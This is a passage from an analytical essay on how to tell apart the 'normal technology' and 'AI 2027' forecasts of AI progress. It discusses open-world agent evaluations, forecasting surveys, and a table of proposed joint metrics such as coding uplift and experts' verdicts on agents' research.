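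Narayanan and Kapoor have also helped set up CRUX, a project for open-world evaluations. In one evaluation, agents had to build an app and upload it to Apple's App Store. Another gives agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem from an unpublished paper. The agents can't find the answer online, and the paper's researchers, who have thought about the problem for months, can judge the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reported that agents did all the engineering in two such cases, but that the researchers rejected both results.

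Two failures in 2026 do little to favor one view over the other, because the *AI 2027* team didn't expect AI to replace researchers that early either. Repeating the experiment every few months would be more useful. If researchers with unpublished papers began to accept most of the agents' work by 2028, that would be hard to explain under the normal-technology view.

Forecasting surveys are easier to run. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey by the AI Digest, which Epoch says helps track something like an "AI 2027 worldview". In January 2026, Lifland invited readers of the AI Futures Project blog to forecast benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion for the year. The benchmark questions are unlikely to distinguish the two views, but the uplift questions might. If Narayanan and Kapoor also submitted forecasts, anyone could calculate the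 likelihood ratio for each answer instead of guessing it.

In their joint statement, the two camps said they were working together on metrics to show which future was coming. The AI Futures Project's list of posts, which runs to October 2026, doesn't include any such metrics. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*, which lists their most important essays up to August 2026, doesn't include any either. That page is only a selection, so the camps may have published the metrics elsewhere, but neither has displayed them prominently.

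Agreeing on metrics in advance matters because each camp currently judges itself. Narayanan and Kapoor run evaluations that bear on their own theory, and the *AI 2027* team grades its own scenario. To their credit, both have published results that fit poorly with their own views. The following observations are good candidates for joint metrics.

| Observation | Expected on the normal-technology view | Expected on the transformative-AI view | Score it would change | Who could measure it |
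|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time between HAL's threshold for a profession and a large change in its jobs or prices | Decades | A few years at most once strong AGI arrives | Difficulty of diffusion | HAL's team for the start, national statistics offices for the effect |
| Share of agents' work at AI companies that nobody checks | Stays low where errors matter | Rises steeply as AI takes over research | Autonomy | Evaluators with access to the companies |
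| A skill such as interviewing clients, learned almost entirely in a laboratory | Poor results without real-world practice | Good results after little real-world practice | Generality | Independent open-world evaluators |
| Forecasts by AI and by trained human teams with simple software | No meaningful lead for AI | A growing lead is possible | Room above human performance | The Forecasting Research Institute |
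| Coding uplift at AI companies through 2027 | Levels off as other work becomes the bottleneck | Rises from about 2 to about 9 | Self-improvement | METR, in trials with the companies' engineers |
| Experts' verdicts on agents' answers to unpublished research problems | Mostly rejections for many years | Mostly acceptances before or soon after AI research is automated | Self-improvement and generality | CRUX, with the papers' authors as judges |
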